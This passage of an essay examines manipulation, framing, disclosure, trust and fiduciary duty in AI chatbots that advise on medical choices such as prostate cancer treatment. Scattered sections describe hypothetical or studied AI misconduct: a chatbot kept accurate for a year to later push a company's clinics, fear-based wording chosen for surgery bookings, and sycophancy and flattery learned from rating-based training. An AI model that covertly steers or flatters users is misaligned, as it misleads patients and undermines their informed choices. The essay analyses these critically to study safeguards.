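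Other philosophers agree that manipulation works against reason but don't claim that it stops people from reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes later work in which Gorin calls manipulation influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. It also quotes Massimo Renzo, who says a manipulator interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason.

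One of Gorin's cases shows the appeal of this. Ms Jackson, who is ninety and has perhaps six months to live, demands an expensive treatment that her doctor has already decided not to give her. He tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she "refuses" it. She thought about a true statement, but she responded to its wording rather than to anything she cares about.

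Gorin also argues that someone can manipulate another person using only good reasons. Suppose a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months, and prepares for it by giving him sensible advice and sound arguments until then. Even if the man has to leave the country and never tells the lie, Gorin thinks he was manipulating his friend all along. A company could do the same with a chatbot, keeping it accurate about medicines for a year so that users will believe it when it starts to recommend the company's clinics. Nobody could detect the plan by checking that year's answers. Gorin's example is awkward for Renzo's account, because the friend believed true things for good reasons. Renzo's account also leaves unclear whether the reasons that count are those a patient recognises or those he would have if he knew more.

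In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that philosophers have paid too much attention to what manipulators intend and too little to what they fail to care about. He says manipulators do not care whether their method reveals any reasons to the other person. His main test is whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons. An honest doctor would have, unlike someone who only wants the operation booked. Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, talk by someone who does not care whether it is true.

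This account covers guilt trips, false jealousy and sound arguments used cynically, but it may cover too much. Klenk accepts that lovers and parents often manipulate harmlessly, so on his account, showing that something is manipulation does not show that it is wrong. He also concedes in his later paper that generative AI might be manipulative by nature, which would leave no way to tell good uses from bad. Training on human ratings, for example, rewards whatever raters like, whether or not it helps them see their reasons. But raters often like an answer because it explains things well, so a chatbot trained this way might pass Klenk's test when it explains something, even if it fails when it flatters.

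Some philosophers doubt that any single definition will work. Felicia Ackerman thinks manipulation has many typical features, such as deceptiveness, pressure and ulterior motives, none of which is necessary or sufficient. Researchers who test models still have to pick a definition, and their choice affects what they can find. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark, defines manipulation as covert, which would exclude Janice's father. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) instead defines it as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason.

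### Whether manipulation needs an intention

Most of these accounts refer to the manipulator's intentions, and it is doubtful whether a language model has any. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, distinguish the general requirement that a manipulator be capable of having intentions from the stricter requirement that the manipulator have a particular intention, such as to cause a faulty belief. To support the general requirement, they cite an odd apology imagined by the philosopher Marcia Baron, in which someone apologizes for manipulating a friend but did not mean to and had no idea it was happening.

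Baron thinks it is enough that someone aims to get their way and is reckless about how, even if they are unaware of it. Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, though Joan does not consciously want them to.

If manipulation requires intentions and a model has none, a chatbot cannot manipulate anyone. A man whom a chatbot frightened into surgery could not then claim it had manipulated him, though he could claim this of a doctor who used the same words to get him to agree. Some researchers avoid this result by dropping the requirement of intent. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) drops it and counts influence as manipulation only if the system's objective encourages it, which excludes mere errors.

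Some papers define intention without assuming that the system has a mind. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), a system counts as intending something if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) describes four conditions under which a system aims at an outcome: it could have acted otherwise, it can recognise when the outcome happens, it predicts that its action will lead to the outcome, and the outcome is advantageous to it. A chatbot connected to a clinic's booking system might meet all four. A chatbot that never learns what the patient decided would fail the second, even if its training had taught it to push him. The prediction condition is also hard to test, because testers cannot easily read a language model's expectations about the world.

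A simpler approach is to look for the intention in the people behind the system. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes inferring it from the designer's aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims or the foreseeable effects. How well this works depends on how the system came to steer people.

If a chain of surgical clinics instructs its chatbot to favour surgery, the chain has the intention and the chatbot carries it out, much as a misleading leaflet would. The chain might instead never mention fear, but use software to test thousands of wordings and keep those after which the most men book an operation. Suppose the wordings that remain are vivid descriptions of spreading cancer. Nobody chose to frighten patients, but the chain wanted bookings and did not care how it got them, which is Baron's combination of aim and recklessness.

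Manipulation is hardest to judge when nobody is trying to steer the user towards a particular choice. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on ratings, aiming only to win approval. Because raters like agreement, the chatbot learns to tell each man considering surgery that whatever he already leans towards is wise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests one could still call such a system manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent this. That seems reasonable once the developer knows that training on ratings can produce sycophancy, and less reasonable before then. A figure that the chatbot invents at random is a different case, since it serves nobody's aim and follows no pattern.

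Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, separates who manipulated from whether someone is a victim of manipulation. He argues that people are victims when an injustice explains, in the right way, what they believe or do, and that technology can cause this without having intentions. On this view, the man in the last example could complain of manipulation before anyone settles whether a language model has intentions, but he would need to show that the flattery wronged him. Intention still matters for deciding whom to blame.

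### One set of facts in several true versions

An adviser can present the ProtecT results in different ways while staying truthful. Each row of this table changes one feature of the answer, and every statement agrees with the trial's 15-year figures.

| What changes | Version that favours surgery | Version that favours monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Survival or death | "With monitoring, 3 men in 100 die of prostate cancer. With surgery, 98 in 100 do not." | "With monitoring, 97 men in 100 do not die of prostate cancer. With surgery, 2 in 100 do." |
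| Relative or absolute risk | "Surgery halves the risk that the cancer spreads." | "Surgery prevents spread in about 5 men in 100." |
| Order | All the figures, with spread first and leakage last | All the figures, with leakage first and spread last |
| Omission | The figures for death and spread, without leakage | The figures for death and leakage, without spread |
| Tone | "For now, you would be living with an untreated cancer." | "For now, you would keep your body as it is while doctors keep watch." |

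An adviser can use relative figures to argue for either option. For example, six months after treatment, men in the surgery group were more than ten times as likely to wear pads as men in the monitoring group.

Suppose an operator uses the versions that favour surgery. If manipulation means bypassing reason, the mixed survival and death figures and the alarming tone are the clearest cases, because they can sway a reader without giving him anything more to weigh. On a strict reading, this definition doesn't cover the omission, because the man still reasons well about the facts he has.

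Under Susser and colleagues' definition, the omission is manipulation, because he can't easily notice a missing figure. So is the use of relative risk, unless he thinks to ask for the baseline risk that surgery halves. The definition works less well for tone, because he can see that the sentence is alarming. If the chatbot said it had worded everything to favour surgery, the influence would no longer be hidden, and probably none of the versions would count as manipulation under the definition.

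Whether any of this is trickery depends on what the operator believes. If the operator thinks the benefit of surgery is small and wants him to think it is large, all five versions could be trickery. If it believes that men worry too little about spread, putting spread first corrects a mistake. None of the versions is manipulation by pressure, because he can decline surgery without penalty.

For Renzo, the operator clearly manipulates the man if it leaves out leakage so that he will not weigh it, or if it picks any wording because the full figures would lead him to a different choice. Klenk's test can be applied to the table only if we know why the operator chose each version. Under this test, an operator that keeps whichever version sells the most operations is manipulating patients, even if that version gives the complete figures in plain language, whereas one that uses survival figures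 because patients in its trials understood them best is not.

The omission is the worst overall, as it would be under the legal duty to disclose material risks. The order of the figures is the easiest to defend, because any answer has to put one figure first.

### Framing that nobody can avoid

A doctor has to describe a treatment's results in terms of deaths or survival, and if she gives both, one has to come first. Some defenders of nudging conclude from this that choosing the frame deliberately is not manipulation. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea of a nudge, argue that people who design choices cannot avoid influencing them and might as well use that influence for good.

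In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle argues that even if some non-rational influence is inevitable, no one is entitled to use it on purpose. He gives the example of Jones, who is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. Jones sees a rival for the same job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was unavoidable, but that does not excuse what Jones did.

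The reply shows that inevitability alone doesn't make deliberate framing acceptable, but not that deliberate framing is always wrong. Jones acts against his rival's interests, whereas a doctor may choose a frame because it helps her patient understand. Jones could also have kept still, but a doctor will use some frame even if she refuses to think about framing. Whether her framing is acceptable therefore depends on why she chooses it.

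A chatbot has less excuse than a doctor for framing options one-sidedly. It can give deaths and survivals together, state both as numbers out of 100 men for every option, and ask the user which outcome he wants to hear about first. A developer could also randomise the order across users so that no option benefits overall, though the order would still slightly influence each user. Clinical studies measure how much framing changes patients' choices, and a developer can measure this in its own product. If the developer finds that one order leads more men to choose surgery and keeps that order, the effect is no longer accidental.

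### Nudging people towards what they say they want

A nudge changes how options appear so that people are more likely to choose one of them, without forbidding any. Susser and colleagues judge nudges by whether they are hidden and whether they exploit a weakness or correct it. Nutrition labels pass this test. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly fails it, though they add that a greater benefit may justify a manipulative nudge. Even a label is not quite neutral, because it may lead people to choose food for health when they would otherwise have chosen it for taste.

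Helpful nudges raise the question of why manipulation would be wrong when it does the person good. Susser and colleagues answer that it harms autonomy, because people who do not know what moved them are not directing their own lives. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, objects that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so the claim that a given technique reduces autonomy needs evidence. Renzo thinks a manipulator uses a person's ability to reason as a tool for the manipulator's ends, even when the end is the person's happiness. His explanation does not depend on a loss of autonomy.

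Nudging is easiest to justify when someone is struggling to do what they themselves want. In another of Gorin's examples, a severely depressed patient struggles to make the decision that fits her own considered judgement, so her doctor words the options in a way that leads her to make it. Gorin calls this manipulation but sees nothing wrong with it, because depression has made her less responsive to reasons and the choice is good by her own standards. In a similar case, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more reserved about this case, suggesting that the friend may be right to do it but that it would have been better to find an honest way.

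Suppose the man with prostate cancer told a chatbot last week that he dreads urinary leakage more than the cancer spreading, and wants monitoring. Tonight he writes in a panic that he wants the operation as soon as possible. The chatbot could try to steer him back to monitoring by switching to reassuring wording without telling him, or it could remind him what he said last week and ask what has changed. The reminder also pushes him towards monitoring, but he can see it and reject it. It also allows that he may have changed his mind, whereas by covertly changing its wording the chatbot would be treating his new preference as a lapse.

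A nudge can help someone who keeps forgetting a daily pill, because they have already decided they want to take it. In a preference-sensitive decision, the person is still working out what they want, so their earlier statements are weak grounds for steering them covertly.

The man might instead have asked the chatbot in advance to calm him down if he panicked. Klenk leaves open whether consent can make manipulation permissible. A tactic he requested is at least not fully hidden, and using it seems acceptable while he can still cancel the request. But the chatbot would then have to judge whether "I want the operation" expresses the panic he warned it about or cancels his request.

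### What an adviser can check

A developer cannot prevent manipulation just by banning phrases. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or of an innocent conversation. Some practical checks are still possible, although each misses something.

Truth is the most straightforward criterion to check, because reviewers can compare an answer with the evidence. A false statement about surgery is a serious fault whether or not it counts as manipulation. But every statement in the table is true, and so was the figure Ms Jackson's doctor gave her.

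Checking for balance would catch most of what the table lists. A reviewer can check whether the answer gives the main benefits and harms of every option in the same format and over the same period. The period matters because surgery looks much worse for leakage at six months than years later. Klenk suggests comparing what a system says with what it would have said if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A developer could approximate this by putting the same question to a copy of the chatbot instructed only to inform. The comparison would expose slanted instructions better than slanted training, because training would affect both answers.

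A balanced answer can mislead when the evidence is uneven, as it would if it reported the trial's findings on spread and on deaths with the same confidence. Completeness can also be used to manipulate. Barnhill borrows an example from the political theorist Robert Goodin, in which a member of Congress overwhelms her audience with unfamiliar programmes and acronyms and then shows a chart with a single red line pointing down. A chatbot that lists forty side effects and then offers one simple conclusion does much the same. A strict rule of balance would also forbid frank recommendations, which informed consent allows.

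Openness about aims means telling users who runs the chatbot, who profits from their choice and whether it has instructions to favour an option. This helps against hidden influence but does little about pressure. Klenk mentions services that make cancelling so tiring that customers give up, often knowing what the company is doing. The chatbot's account of its aims is not reliable enough, so the developer has to disclose the aims it trained and tested the chatbot for. Even an honest developer may not know about an accidental bias from training.

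The remaining check is whether the user would object if he learned how the chatbot had influenced him. Susser and colleagues observe that people who discover they have been manipulated feel played. Ms Jackson would surely object, and so would a man who learned that a clinic had chosen his chatbot's wording by how many bookings it produced. This check covers more than the others because it applies to motives as well as words, and it does not require an agreed definition of manipulation.

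Asking whether people object to how they were influenced can still misjudge both legitimate influence and manipulation. A man who regrets his operation may feel manipulated by an honest answer, while one who is pleased with it may not care how he came to choose it. Influence can also remove the objection, as in Klenk's example of a system that persuades its users that covert influence is legitimate. A developer could reduce these problems by describing the method to people who have not yet made the decision and asking whether they would accept it. But people may judge the method differently when they are frightened and need to choose.

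## How gaps in expertise, information and trust change the duties

A developer or an outside reviewer can run most of these checks, but the user usually can't. He lacks the medical knowledge to judge the answer, he can't see who configured the chatbot, and he has little evidence about whether it deserves his trust. Patients face similar problems with doctors, and much of medical ethics is a response to them. Each gap calls for a different response from an AI adviser.

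### The user cannot check the advice

Suppose a chatbot recommends surgery to the man with prostate cancer and gives its reasons. If he can't tell whether the recommendation is sound, he probably can't judge the reasons either, but a fluent explanation may still make him more confident.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people judge a chatbot they can't easily check. Participants answered 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and answered again. In the first four discussions, the chatbot built up a record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. When they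 weren't told the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, and they showed no sign of having learned which chatbot to trust.

Explanations did not solve the problem. A discussion with the chatbot persuaded people more than a bare statement of the answer did, but the chatbot was little more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a falsehood, except with participants who were already very confident. The questions were deliberately hard. Students in a preliminary test got 47% of them right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. The results are therefore a fair guide to how people respond to advice they can't check, but a poor guide when they know the subject well.

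An explanation is more useful when the user can check part of it. If a chatbot tells a man, "I suggest monitoring because you said leakage would bother you more than a higher risk of spread," he can correct the claim about his preferences. Because he can't check the medical claim, the developer has to test it and make the chatbot state how uncertain that claim is.

In *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu draw a similar conclusion about AI systems that nobody can interpret. They would judge a medical AI by the risk of using it, whether or not anyone can explain its output. A hospital would first ask whether there is good scientific reason to expect the system to work, then what could go wrong when staff and patients use it, and finally how its likely harms compare with its benefits. A minimal-risk system could go into ordinary use with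 monitoring, while a high-risk one would count as experimental and need closer supervision, stronger clinical evidence and approval from a research ethics committee.

One proposed formula scores a harm by multiplying its probability, its severity and the uncertainty about both, where uncertainty is 1 divided by confidence. A harm with probability 0.1 and severity 10 scores 1 if a hospital is fully confident in those numbers, and 2 if its confidence is 0.5. This is suitably cautious for harms, but the proposal uses the same formula for benefits, and taken literally it gives a benefit more weight when the evidence for it is weaker.

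Mourão and Juliasse (2026), in *Accountability for large language models in health care*, object that sorting systems by risk doesn't settle who is accountable for a failure. Under their standard, a hospital may rely on a language model only if the evidence matches the stakes, clinicians have the time and authority to overrule it, and someone has accepted responsibility for each foreseeable failure in advance. For a chatbot that assesses how urgent patients' symptoms are, that would mean naming people at the vendor, in the hospital's management and in its emergency department.

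Both proposals assume an institution that decides whether to adopt the system. When the man consults a general-purpose chatbot at home, the developer has made that decision instead of a hospital. Because the developer gains from releasing the system, someone independent needs to check the developer's assessment of it.

### What each side knows

The adviser also lacks information. The chatbot may know the results of the prostate cancer trial, but only the man knows how he feels about leakage, whether he has a partner, and what his work demands of him. Under British law, doctors must take account of a patient's particular concerns if they know or ought to know of them. The "ought to know" standard matters for a chatbot because, if its duties covered only what users volunteered, a developer could reduce those duties by having it ask no questions.

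Users may tell an AI more than they would tell a human adviser. In *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing*, Vereckey describes research by Eric So of MIT with Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang of the University of Chicago. In one experiment, 965 people imagined a problem such as heavy credit card debt. Most wanted to explain it to a human adviser when the debt came from medical bills, but not when it came from frivolous spending. In another, with 744 people, participants were also more drawn to the AI when it was described as highly skilled. In a third, people wrote to an adviser about an embarrassing financial or technical problem of their own. They justified their behaviour 33% of the time when writing to a human and 15% of the time when writing to an AI.

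People who make fewer excuses do not necessarily disclose more, and the first two experiments used imagined situations. Still, a man may well find it easier to type questions about erections and leakage than to ask a surgeon he has just met.

This candour makes better advice possible, and it also creates a duty of confidentiality. Eric So points out that the appeal of a nonjudgmental machine disappears if users worry that a person will eventually read what they wrote. A company that lets staff read conversations should therefore tell users before they confide in the chatbot, while they can still choose to keep things to themselves.

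Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, would go further and bar companies from sharing, selling or otherwise using what people tell a chatbot in ways that harm them. Companies could share it with third parties only with the user's explicit permission, apart from exceptional cases such as criminal investigations. The ban on harmful use matters as much as the ban on sharing, because a company could use a man's fear of hospitals to steer him without telling anyone else about it.

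Confidentiality can conflict with the duty to notice harm. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that developers must look for problems that build up over weeks, such as a chatbot reinforcing someone's delusions, because a person reading one reply at a time may not see them. Lange concedes that this duty also gives developers power over users, since developers have to observe them more closely. Automated analysis of patterns across many users would intrude less than staff reading individual conversations, but users should know about either.

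A chatbot should also tell the man when his surgeon needs to know something he has confided to it. She can't explain the risks that matter to him if only the chatbot knows which ones those are.

The information users lack is often about the company behind the chatbot. In Erickson's example, someone asks about small-business loans on a platform that has taken money from payday lenders. Expertise would not help the user discover this. A surgeon could check every figure in a chatbot's answer about prostate cancer and still not know that a chain of clinics had paid for the answer. The operator could easily disclose such payments. Researchers have tested, with both human and AI advisers, whether disclosing a conflict of interest protects people.

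### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, that trust is the wrong thing to aim for, because it benefits the person who gives it only if it is well placed. A swindler can gain a lot from misplaced trust. To place trust well, people need evidence that a particular person or institution is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. Opinion polls don't supply that evidence. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, but a patient can learn nothing about his own surgeon from that result. O'Neill also mocks the claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be wrong. Companies that sell AI advice want people to trust it, but the number of people who use a chatbot is equally weak evidence about its medical advice.

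In the Holberg Prize interview *What ought we do?*, she describes the aim as trusting the trustworthy and mistrusting the untrustworthy. Trust should not match trustworthiness by accident. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives the usual criterion from research on industrial automation: trust in a system is appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A man who trusts an accurate chatbot because it writes warmly has been lucky, because he would also trust an inaccurate one that wrote the same way. This worry is realistic, since Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion.

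Researchers typically measure appropriate trust by varying a system's reliability and seeing how often people follow its advice. This works for questions with a correct answer. But when the best choice depends on a person's own preferences, they may trust a chatbot's figures completely and still have good reason to reject its recommendation.

In a lecture published by the University of Cambridge, O'Neill observes that people need trust only because guarantees are incomplete. Patients cannot get a guarantee that a doctor's advice is good, but several institutions give them indirect evidence. Users of general-purpose chatbots have less evidence of this kind.

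| What can back trust | A doctor | A general-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | A regulator grants it and can withdraw it | The developer decides when to release, change or withdraw the product |
| Liability | An injured patient can sue for negligence | The vendor may disclaim responsibility for medical harm |
| Professional duty | The doctor must put the patient's interests first | The company has no general duty of this kind to users |
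| Continuing relationship | The doctor may know the patient for years and see how treatment turns out | The chatbot may store past conversations, but the model behind it can change between them |

The table's entries for doctors describe the system at its best. Many patients meet their surgeon only once, and few know how that surgeon's results compare with those of others. A chatbot is easier to assess in one respect, because evaluators can give it the same thousand cases and keep every answer, which no doctor would have time for. But the results apply only to the version tested, so Mourão and Juliasse want vendors to notify hospitals of every model change and hospitals to test again before they continue. A private user may not know that the model has changed.

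### Disclosing more, or disclosing less

O'Neill's experience with medical consent suggests that telling users more can fail to make up for wide gaps in expertise, information and trust. Patients and research volunteers receive long forms that many of them can't understand, and their signatures protect the hospital from liability. She recalls television dramas in which one doctor shouts to another, "have you consented her?", as if consent were something done to the patient. Similarly, if a chatbot showed the man with prostate cancer its developer's complete safety documentation, he would have many more facts but hardly any better idea of whether to believe its advice. Detailed disclosure is still useful because auditors and regulators can understand it, but a document written for experts doesn't inform the user.

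O'Neill would rather give people a simplified, honest account that they can use. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) reports an experiment that supports her. Participants read transcripts from a game show and judged who was lying, with help from an AI adviser. When the adviser was poor and participants didn't know it, they did worse than they would have alone. Once they learned how accurate it was, their performance recovered. A good adviser improved their judgement whether or not they knew its accuracy. The correct answers that helped participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments were similarly brief.

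Both experiments used questions whose answers the researchers knew. The man with prostate cancer will not find out whether the chatbot's advice was right before he has to choose. Even after 15 years he will learn little from his own case, because few men die of prostate cancer in that time whichever option they start with. Evidence about the chatbot's accuracy has to come from tests on other cases, and somebody has to summarise it for him.

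Summaries can mislead too. O'Neill criticises school rankings that count exam passes as if all subjects were equivalent. A single accuracy score for a chatbot could mislead in the same way by averaging simple questions about drug names with hard ones about whether to operate. The man needs to know how well the chatbot handles questions like his, or that nobody has tested this. Shorter disclosure also gives more power to whoever decides what to include. An operator that wants to sell surgery could dismiss the leakage figures as a distracting detail. Telling people less is therefore safe only if whoever selects the information is acting in their interest.

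### A duty of loyalty

A fiduciary has a legal duty to act loyally in the interest of someone who depends on them, as a lawyer does for a client. Balkin (2015), in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, proposed extending a version of this duty to online companies. Clients depend on the expertise of doctors and lawyers, cannot easily monitor them, and confide in them with their encouragement, so these professionals must not misuse what they learn. Online companies also invite trust, and they keep their operations secret, so Balkin would treat many of them as "information fiduciaries", though perhaps with narrower duties than a doctor's.

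Khan and Pozen, in *Symposium*, criticised the proposal, using Facebook as their main example. Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, who often gain from what harms users, and its revenue came from advertisers. The company gave users access to a network, not expert judgement, and collected far more personal data than this required. Surveys suggested that over two-thirds of its users didn't know it classified their interests and traits, whereas a professional's client understands and approves the main terms of the relationship. They also feared that calling Facebook a fiduciary would distract lawmakers from its business model and dominance.

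Some of this criticism does not apply to AI advisers, which give individual advice on specialised questions and often need sensitive information to do it well. But their users may understand the provider's business no better than Facebook's users understood Facebook's, and the problem of divided loyalty remains. Subscriptions make a company less dependent on advertisers, but it still profits when subscribers keep coming back. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) reports that some critics consider the proposal incompatible with the corporate law of Delaware, where many large American companies are registered. That obstacle seems surmountable, since directors already have to obey laws that cost shareholders money, and a statute could add a duty to users.

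Erickson bases the duty on how companies design chatbots. If a product seems to understand people and presents itself as their adviser, its maker takes on an adviser's responsibilities. Erickson answers the objection that a chatbot is a tool, and tools owe no loyalty, by arguing that tools such as hammers do not offer personal guidance on every part of life, and that the duty can fall on the companies in any case. Erickson also thinks a loyal chatbot need not be overprotective. It could still answer a question about vaping and warn of the risks, as a sensible adviser would, but Erickson admits that it is hard to say which harms a chatbot should refuse to help with.

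Lange gives developers four duties to people who use an assistant over an extended period:

- **Loyalty:** they must not put their own interests above the user's.
- **Care:** they must make competent decisions and find out what they need to know to do so.
- **Good faith:** they must revise the system for purposes consistent with what users reasonably expect of it.
- **Candour:** they must disclose important facts, including later changes.

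On this view, a conflict of interest breaches loyalty even if it harms nobody, just as a trustee does wrong by investing the trust's money in her own venture even if the venture succeeds. This rule suits advice well because the harm advice causes can be very hard to prove. A man who suspects that a chatbot pushed him into surgery, for example, would have to show what he would have chosen otherwise.

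A developer must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who shape the chatbot's answers and by letting outsiders review its training. If that is also impossible, it must stop the activity. Neutralising a conflict is harder for a chatbot than for a financial adviser, whose commission is separate from the advice, because developers may train a model directly on measures of engagement, so that the conflict shapes every answer. Lange is more lenient about users' ratings, which are an imperfect guide to their interests. Relying on them is at first a failure of competence, and becomes disloyal when a developer knows that they reward flattery but doesn't correct for it because doing so would reduce engagement.

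Because Lange restricts the duties to extended use, someone who has confided in a general-purpose assistant for months is owed all four, but a man who opens an app for the first time after his biopsy may be owed none. Yet he is no better able to check the advice than a regular user, and he may act on it within days. Erickson's version handles his case better because the duties depend on how the product is presented.

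Loyalty also requires more than having no conflict of interest. In *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, Zaino describes a chatbot that Eric So, Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross designed to challenge people's financial misconceptions. It produced large and lasting corrections, while an off-the-shelf chatbot did about as well as asking people to pause and think again. Eric So attributes the difference partly to sycophancy. A developer with no stake in the man's decision could therefore still fail him by letting its chatbot agree that monitoring means no further tests.

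A loyal adviser can still be wrong. Users who can't see a conflict of interest also can't tell whether the developer has dealt with it, so auditors need to enforce the duty of loyalty, and users need a short account of what the auditors found.

### When the AI is the better judge

Plato argued against democracy by saying that people should submit to those who are able to govern, just as a sick man must go to the physician. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this comparison to ask why one patient with no medical training may overrule any number of doctors. The question becomes more pressing when an AI is more accurate than the doctors.

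In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system of AI agents that ask questions, order tests and make a diagnosis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that it was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On 325 more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. Much of this ability comes from the underlying models. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 79% on the hard cases with only a short prompt. An earlier study in *Science*, described in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), found that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed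 doctors, including on the records of real emergency patients.

The physicians in Microsoft's comparison worked alone, and the specialists who would normally handle the hardest cases did not take part. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* adds that the exchanges were written simulations based on case files, and that the scores measure diagnosis, not treatment safety or patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study in which real patients use the system.

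These results can make it reasonable to defer to the AI on a diagnosis. Of every 100 emergency cases like those in the study, the AI is right in 80 and the doctor in 47. No matter how much their errors overlap, the AI alone is right in 33 more cases than the doctor alone. Someone who hears two different diagnoses and knows nothing else about the case should therefore think the AI's diagnosis is more likely to be correct.

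People who consult an AI system about their health may not get the accuracy that researchers measured. Mourão and Juliasse cite a study in which language models alone identified the right medical condition 94.9% of the time, while members of the public who consulted them did so in fewer than 34.5% of their responses, no better than people using other resources. A user may leave out a symptom or misread the answer. The system in Microsoft's study could also order tests, which a chatbot on a phone usually can't.

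An adviser's good record also makes its remaining errors more dangerous. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, chatbots that had been right four times in a row could still persuade people of a false answer in the fifth discussion. The more sensible it is to defer to an adviser, the fewer users will catch a mistake or a slant, so greater accuracy increases the developer's duties of care and loyalty.

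The choice between treatments is different because it depends on the patient's preferences. In the British prostate cancer trial, surgery prevented the cancer from spreading in about 5 men in 100, compared with monitoring, and left roughly 10 more in 100 wearing pads for leakage years later. If these were the only two outcomes, surgery would be the better choice only for a man who thought the spread of his cancer more than twice as bad as lasting leakage. A more accurate AI could replace the averages with figures for his age and tumour. It could also tell him how similar men felt about their choice afterwards, which he would be wise to consider. But he would still have to judge from his own values how much worse the spread of cancer would be than leakage, and medical accuracy cannot establish that.

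A person being advised also keeps the right to refuse when he is mistaken about the facts. The encyclopedia describes a patient who turns down a safe and urgent operation because of a simple misunderstanding that there is no time to correct. Medical practice still forbids doctors to restrain him and operate. Some philosophers would allow force in cases like this because they think the refusal doesn't express what he rationally wants. Others hold that a person should have the final say over some matters even when uninformed. An AI adviser has a weaker claim to override a refusal than a surgeon in an emergency, because it usually has time to explain.

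## Clinical studies of disclosure, framing and understanding

People don't always understand an explanation, even when there is time to give one. Doctors have worked under consent rules for decades, and researchers have tested what patients understand, how wording changes their choices, and what happens when an adviser discloses a conflict of interest. Their results are a reasonable guide to what the same rules could achieve with a chatbot.

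### What people understand after they consent

*The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that gave clinical trial participants a questionnaire about what they had agreed to. The studies had between 29 and 1,835 participants. The review excluded studies that only asked people whether they felt well informed.

Most participants knew they could leave the trial (63% to 100%, depending on the study) and that taking part was voluntary (54% to 96%). They often understood less about the trial itself. The share who understood randomisation, meaning that chance decided their treatment, ranged from 10% to 96%. In a Canadian study, 13% of eye patients and 49% of rheumatology patients understood the idea of a placebo. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, only 7% of participants understood the risks.

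In an American study of 50 cancer patients, only 20% understood that the experimental treatment might not help them and carried extra risks, and over 30% did not know that other treatments existed. Even Dougherty, who does not require full understanding, thinks a person must know that there are alternatives.

The ranges are wide partly because the questionnaires differed, and partly because some researchers tested people within an hour and others up to five years later, when a wrong answer may only show that someone has forgotten. Patients having ordinary treatment do not need to understand placebos, but Pietrzykowski and Smilowska still expect them to do no better than trial participants, because trial staff probably explain more carefully than busy clinicians do. A survey at a cancer centre, *Any progress in informed consenting for cancer treatment?*, gives some support for this. Its patients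 felt well informed, but many could not correctly state their diagnosis or the aims of their treatment, and some wrote only "cancer".

Patients also tend to overestimate their own understanding. In an Argentine study of 105 people, 51% rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% showed high knowledge when tested. More than four in five remembered reading the whole consent form.

Simpler forms help. In a Romanian study, *Understanding Informed Consent*, participants scored an average of 6.81 out of 8 on a test about a standardised consent scenario, though the test has no validated pass mark. Adding information has mixed effects. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* summarises a 1998 review in which people who received more information were generally more aware that the trial was research and that they could refuse, but too much detail about side effects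 seemed to overburden them. Giving people more information and more time also tended to lower the share who agreed to take part, but this drop doesn't show whether people declined because they were better informed or because a long list of side effects put them off.

### How far wording moves a choice

Barbara McNeil, Amos Tversky and colleagues published the classic experiment on medical framing in 1982. *Flipping Patients and Frames* describes how patients and Harvard physicians chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered clearly better life expectancy after five years but a slightly higher risk of immediate death. Some participants saw the results as chances of survival, and others saw the same results as chances of death. The wording shifted the preferences of both patients and doctors, so medical training did not protect against it.

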